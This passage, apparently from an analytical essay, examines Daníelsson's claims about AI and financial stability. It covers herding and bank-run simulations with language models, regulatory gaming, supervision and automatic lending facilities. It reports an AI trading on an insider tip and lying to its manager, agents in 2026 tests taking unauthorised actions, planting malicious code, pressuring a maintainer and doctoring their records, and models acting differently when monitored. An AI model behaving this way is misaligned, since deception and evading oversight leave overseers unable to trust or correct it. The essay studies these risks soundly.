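Daníelsson's account of bank treasuries suggests that AI could do more lasting damage there than in trading. A trading program buys and sells in particular markets, and prices can recover once it stops if the firms behind the trades are still sound. A treasury system that refuses loans and withdraws funding could bankrupt a firm before anyone reversed the decision. But that depends on banks letting software act alone. His argument is mostly about what banks may do in future, since he said in December 2025 that people still made the decisions in many areas of finance, although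 firms were moving towards letting AI operate under supervision.

### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

Experiments with language models offer some direct evidence. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee, economists in the Federal Reserve system, repeated a study of herding, which here means ignoring your own information to copy other traders. In the original study, 32 finance professionals in London traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each had a private signal that was right 70% of the time and could see what earlier traders had done. Hansen and Lee gave the same task to four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon.

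In one version of the experiment, the models followed their private signals in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In the other version, the figures were 97% and 51%. The models ignored their signals in favour of the trading history in 0–9% of decisions, while the humans did so in about 20%. When the models ignored their signals, they traded against the crowd.

Two details weaken this apparent evidence against Danielsson. In the second version, copying others would have been more profitable in over a third of decisions, but the models failed to do it. When Hansen and Lee told them when copying was optimal, the models copied in 47% of decisions, and a bank would presumably tune its software for profit in a similar way. Hansen and Lee also say they did not test monoculture, which is different from herding. If every bank's AI draws the same conclusion from the same data,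 the banks will all sell together even if each AI faithfully follows its own signal.

Ross and colleagues came closer to testing that by giving seven models 64 market scenarios. They measured how similar the models' trades were after removing the part explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value. More capable models traded more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If that holds generally, spreading business across several AI vendors would not help much. But seven models is a small sample, and *Machine Spirits* (2026), another study of language models in simulated asset markets, found that different models behaved very differently.

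Ross and colleagues then let models trade in a simulated market alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the models had accurate information, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value as the share of AI traders rose. Next they added commentary to every model's instructions, all of it claiming that the official estimate of value was 25–30% too high. The average pricing error in a market of only AI traders was then five to seven times as large as in a market of only random traders.

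That resembles Danielsson's prediction of calmer ordinary days and worse extremes. But the commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured whether the models followed instructions. Random traders are also easy to beat in the first part of the experiment, but hard to beat in the second because they ignore all news, including the false commentary. Comparing the models with human traders who read the same commentary would be more informative.

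The experiment closest to the choice between running and staying is by Fu and colleagues. Fifteen copies of a language model played depositors at a bank that could survive if enough of them stayed. Over twelve rounds, each could choose whether to withdraw. Across seven models, the bank failed in 77% of simulations, and with four of the models it failed every time. When depositors could form coalitions and bind themselves to stay, the failure rate fell to 26%.

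The simulation had no human comparison, and the researchers chose a bank weak enough for either outcome to be possible. The design may also have encouraged failure, because each depositor stated a probability of withdrawing and the computer then drew the action at random. A depositor who stated 5% in every round would still have had a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point. The 77% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often real AI systems would run on a bank, though the fall to 26% suggests that the rules they operate under matter a great deal. In another simulation, *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), 81% of uninsured depositors withdrew but only 35% of insured ones did, so language models respond to deposit insurance much as theory predicts people will.

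Danielsson's argument depends most on how AI systems behave when survival is at stake, which is also where there is the least evidence. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents herd more when markets are under stress.

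## How can private AI get around regulation, and what should the authorities do?

Danielsson also worries that, on ordinary days, banks' AI can look for ways to satisfy financial rules without making the bank any safer. This is one form of optimisation against the system, which means searching for gaps in the rules to make a profit or cause damage. The micro rulebook is a good target because it is public and changes slowly. An AI system can compare thousands of ways of arranging the same business and pick the cheapest one that meets the rules. In his 2026 slides, Danielsson calls this "adversarial compliance" and argues that the most damaging forms will be legal.

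### Meeting the rules without becoming safer

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, think banks can use AI to find substitutes that count for less in the leverage ratio than the investments they replace. This ratio compares a bank's capital with the total size of its exposures. If a bank borrows 100 to buy bonds, for example, the whole 100 counts. The bank can take on the same gains and losses without owning the bonds by using a derivative, a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. The ratio may count that contract as much less than 100.

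*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), a paper for the annual Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers, gives a similar example. A bank tells its trading AI to earn as much as possible while keeping value-at-risk below a limit. But value-at-risk ignores the size of the rarest losses. If the limit concerns losses expected one day in 100, a trade that earns a little on most days and loses 1,000 on one day in 200 looks safe. The software can choose that trade without intending to deceive anyone.

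People have exploited gaps like these for decades, and Danielsson's examples of AI doing so are hypothetical. AI would make the gaps faster and easier to find. He adds that the same software increasingly writes the reports that supervisors read, and that banks with similar AI may have similar hidden exposures, which would all be revealed at once in a crisis.

Danielsson and Uthemann call the supervisor's position the "defender's dilemma" because the supervisor has to watch every gap, while a bank, criminal or hostile state needs only one. If there were 200 possible gaps and the supervisor closed each with 99% reliability, there would still be an 87% chance that at least one stayed open, assuming the failures are independent.

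They expect the attackers' advantage to grow as AI improves. That is not obvious, because supervisors can also use AI to search the rulebook for gaps, and can then close a gap for every bank at once. Supervisors also hold confidential data from many banks, which no single bank has. Their greater handicap may be that they adopt AI more slowly. Danielsson points out that a bank that avoids AI earns lower profits, while supervisors face no similar pressure.

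### Why fines may not work

Supervisors normally influence banks through fines, bans and threats to bonuses. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party (the principal) tries to get another (the agent) to act in its interest. AI adds a further step, because the bank must in turn control its AI. In a September 2025 article for the Systemic Risk Centre, Danielsson and Uthemann argue that fines and lost bonuses do not deter an algorithm. It may also be impossible to tell whether the bank, its executives, the vendor or the model's developers should be held responsible for a bad decision.

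But the bank still cares about fines, and can train or restrict its AI to avoid them. So punishment fails mainly where the bank cannot tell what its AI is doing, or where nobody can establish who was at fault.

The experiment Danielsson cites most often on this point dates from 2023. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, trade shares for a simulated company. The company was doing badly, and the model had failed to find promising ordinary trades. It then received a tip about an unannounced merger. It had been told that the company's management disapproved of insider trading.

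GPT-4 traded on the tip in about three-quarters of the runs. In roughly 90% of those cases it hid the real reason from its manager without being told to, and it usually kept up the lie when questioned. But the researchers designed the situation to tempt the model, so the rates do not measure how often trading software would break the law in normal use. GPT-4 was less willing to use the tip when the risk of getting caught was high, though it sometimes still did. This complicates Danielsson's claim that punishment does not deter AI.

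Tests in 2026 found deception in much more capable models. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on cyber tests in which AI agents had open internet access and the developers' safeguards were switched off. Brunnermeier recounts that the agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

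The 8% of runs with unauthorised actions can't be compared directly with GPT-4's three-quarters because the tasks and temptations were different. But the newer result shows that greater capability has not removed the problem.

### From rejecting AI to building it

In 2022 Danielsson and his co-authors recommended rejecting AI for macro policy wherever the problems they had identified applied. By July 2024 the advice was very different. In *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) told the authorities to develop their own AI, connect it to the banks' AI, set up automatic lending and work with private firms. The 2025 papers mostly develop these proposals.

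They changed their position because they now expect banks to use AI whatever the authorities prefer, so an authority that responds only at human speed could make the banks' AI more likely to run. This is a reasonable response to new circumstances, but it does not answer the 2022 objections. Danielsson still argues that AI is least reliable in a crisis.

The conflict is clearest in Danielsson and Uthemann's May 2025 proposal for a central bank AI that would watch for weaknesses, test possible interventions on the banks' AI during a crisis, and carry out the best one, either alone or under human supervision. This closely resembles giving responsibility for the financial system to BoB, the fictional central bank bot they had used as a warning. Danielsson's December 2025 slides list only lending under rules fixed in advance. Such lending does not depend on an AI's judgement in a crisis, so it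 is easier to reconcile with his earlier work.

### Expertise and the problem of shared vendors

Danielsson wants the staff responsible for financial stability, rather than the IT or innovation department, to lead the authorities' work on AI. He says the authorities should hire machine-learning specialists, train existing staff, give them a secure place to experiment, and put AI experts on the committees that oversee financial stability. These are his least controversial proposals, since an authority needs AI expertise even if it decides to use little AI itself.

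Obtaining the AI is harder. Danielsson and Uthemann estimate that a high-quality private system costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and doubt that most authorities could build one. In a February 2025 column, republished by Naked Capitalism, they recommended outsourcing critical AI functions to outside vendors. By September they favoured vendors in the authority's own country, because it would have more control over them.

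But a supervisor that buys the same models as the banks joins the risk monoculture it is supposed to detect. Danielsson acknowledges in his 2026 slides that the authorities can be "behind and inside the monoculture at once". A local vendor would help with confidentiality, but not with shared blind spots if its product runs on one of the same few models. Ross and colleagues found that models from different companies traded about as similarly as models from the same company, so even a different model might not help much.

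According to the slides, the next chapter will offer a policy response that combines AI capability with no single point of failure. In that chapter, *The global financial system in 2026*, Danielsson (2026) repeats that AI will speed up crises, but his section on resilience is about the financial system in general. He recommends a wider variety of financial institutions, easier entry for new business models and rules tailored to each type of firm. Different kinds of institutions are less likely to sell the same assets at once, so this is a sensible remedy for monoculture. It would help less if they all relied on the same AI.

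### Watching the banks' AI

The simplest monitoring proposal is an AI registry. Banks would tell the supervisor which AI systems they use for important tasks, who supplied them and what data the developers trained them on. If most large banks used the same model to manage their cash, the supervisor would know before a crisis that they might all withdraw funding together. A registry would not show how the systems behave, but it would require no new technology and would not rely on AI to make decisions.

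Danielsson considers it unrealistic to demand full explanations of how a model reaches its decisions, so he would have supervisors test its behaviour through AI-to-AI links. For example, a supervisor's AI could query the banks' systems on how they would respond if a bond fell by 5%. If the responses implied enough sales to push the fall to 8%, it would repeat the query with 8%, and continue until the responses settled or the simulated market collapsed. The supervisor could then see how far a proposed intervention would change the result. The banks would not have to hand over their underlying data.

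Danielsson and Uthemann compare this with the Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario, whose final report appeared in 2024. In that exercise, financial firms worked out how they would respond to a market shock and could adjust their plans as conditions changed. Danielsson and Uthemann say that AI could run this kind of exercise much faster, with more than two rounds and less work for the firms.

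A person taking part in such an exercise can misjudge what their firm would do, and an AI might likewise give different answers in a test than in a crisis. In experiments that Brunnermeier cites, some models behaved differently when they had signs that someone was monitoring them. Where people still make the final decision, the AI would have to predict what the bank's directors would do, which the directors may not know themselves. The links may therefore work better for routine compliance than for finding out who would run.

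Danielsson and Uthemann propose federated learning as a way around limits on sharing data between authorities. Each authority trains a copy of a model on its own data and shares only the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A central system combines the weights into a common model and can send it back for further training. Danielsson and Uthemann say the method has already worked well in detecting fraud and money laundering.

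They are also too confident in arguing that there is practically no way to recover the original data from the weights. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed training images and text from the kind of updates that participants exchange in shared training. Authorities would therefore need additional protection, such as encryption. Federated learning is also better at finding patterns that occur in each country's data than at adding up who owes what to whom, so a shared model might still have missed the build-up of structured credit before 2008.

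### Lending that starts automatically

Danielsson's most ambitious remaining proposal is the triggered facility, in which a central bank would commit in advance to lend when a market indicator crossed a set threshold, with no meeting or human approval. Borrowers would have to provide collateral worth more than the loan. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that large firms other than banks might also need access, since they too can be forced to sell assets.

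Danielsson thinks central banks' deliberate vagueness about rescues becomes dangerous when AI has to predict whether help will come in time. If investors rely heavily on the same public information, they may all stay or all run, depending on what they expect the others to do. A credible promise of lending could prevent such a run.

Suppose a bond trades at 100 and the central bank has promised to lend freely against it if the price falls to 90. Firms that need cash can then borrow instead of selling, so the price is less likely to fall much further. A strategy that makes money only if the bond falls to 80 becomes unattractive. Danielsson argues that AI systems would therefore not coordinate on it, which also limits moral hazard, the temptation to take more risk because someone else will bear the losses.

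This answers part of the objection that a public trigger gives AI another fixed target. It does not deter a strategy that pays off when the price is 92, and a firm that wants central bank money may gain from pushing the price down to 90. Firms might also borrow more beforehand because they expect the lending to limit their losses. In his December slides, Daníelsson accepts that a badly designed facility would allow gaming. He and Uthemann argue for the facility but do not include the lending in their formal model, so they have not shown how large these effects would be.

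An automatic rule also cannot distinguish a price fall caused by panic from one caused by a real loss of value. In the second case, the central bank could lend to firms that are already bankrupt, and collateral would only limit its losses.

Danielsson's own work raises two further difficulties. In his chapter on the global financial system, he compares intervening in every crisis to putting out every forest fire, which lets undergrowth build up until a fire is too big to stop. A trigger set too close to normal market movements would have the same effect. He also warns in his AI slides that a cyberattack could disable the payment systems that carry emergency money. A facility that starts in seconds would then be of little use.

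### Simpler rules, human markets or higher buffers

Brunnermeier similarly fears that AI may come to understand central banks better than they understand it. Traders could then manoeuvre a central bank into having to support them, and it would realise this only afterwards. He presents this as an adverse scenario to prepare for, not a forecast, and thinks AI's benefits probably outweigh its risks.

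He recommends strict, simple rules, because a finely tuned rule has more places to look for gaps. He admits that simple rules penalise safe and dangerous activity alike. Like Danielsson, he thinks that deliberate vagueness will stop working, since AI can infer a hidden policy from past behaviour. The only unpredictability he would allow is genuine randomness within announced limits. That idea could improve the triggered facility. If the central bank drew the threshold at random between 88 and 92, firms would still know that help was coming, but would find it harder to aim for the exact price.

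Brunnermeier also proposes separate markets for AI and for slower human trading. If the AI market failed, essential trading could move to the human one, which would make it more realistic to switch the AI off. However, trading would be less efficient on ordinary days. The proposal addresses the doubt that he and Danielsson share about kill switches, but only for trading. It would not stop a bank's treasury from withdrawing funding, which is the behaviour Danielsson fears most.

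A report for the ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee in December 2025 relies more on existing tools. In their summary, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026) say that recalibrating existing policies is "likely sufficient" to keep the financial system resilient. Their priority is to adjust capital and liquidity requirements for the speed and scale of AI. For example, the liquidity coverage ratio requires banks to hold enough liquid assets for 30 days of stress. If AI makes depositors and lenders withdraw money faster than the rule assumes, banks may need to hold more. The report also calls for reviewing competition policy, trading halts, disclosure and the rules on insider trading.

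Danielsson shares the worry about the liquidity rule but trusts buffers less. He argues that no buffer can protect against a large shock, and that requirements based on similar risk estimates encourage banks to act alike. Still, higher liquidity requirements would help in a fast run whether or not AI caused it, and they do not depend on an AI behaving as expected. They would do little about the risk of many firms using the same model. Cecchetti and colleagues accept that this problem and dependence on a few AI providers may require more fundamental changes, so they are closer to Danielsson than "likely sufficient" suggests.

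Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden raised a similar concern at a European Central Bank conference in June 2026. She warned that AI agents trained in similar ways on similar data could all react alike and cause a "market meltdown". She said that this might require new rules, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*. Her warning supports Danielsson's diagnosis but none of his specific remedies.

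Cecchetti and colleagues highlight Danielsson and Uthemann's papers, among others, but do not argue against them directly. Brunnermeier does not present his paper as a reply to Danielsson either. The disagreement is mostly over how much of the existing system the authorities need to change.

### Who has adopted his proposals?

Danielsson's clearest example of an authority with independent AI is the Bank of Korea, which runs its own platform on a Korean model. He calls it the exception and does not say that it acted on his advice. He and Uthemann note that some existing crisis facilities start automatically, but they give no example of an authority that has connected its AI directly to banks' systems.

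Between December 2025 and March 2026, S&P Global interviewed senior officials at six supervisory authorities and one international financial institution. It found that poor data, shortages of skilled staff, inadequate computing infrastructure and institutional obstacles were slowing supervisors' use of AI. Those constraints make a registry a more realistic starting point than a network of AI-to-AI links.
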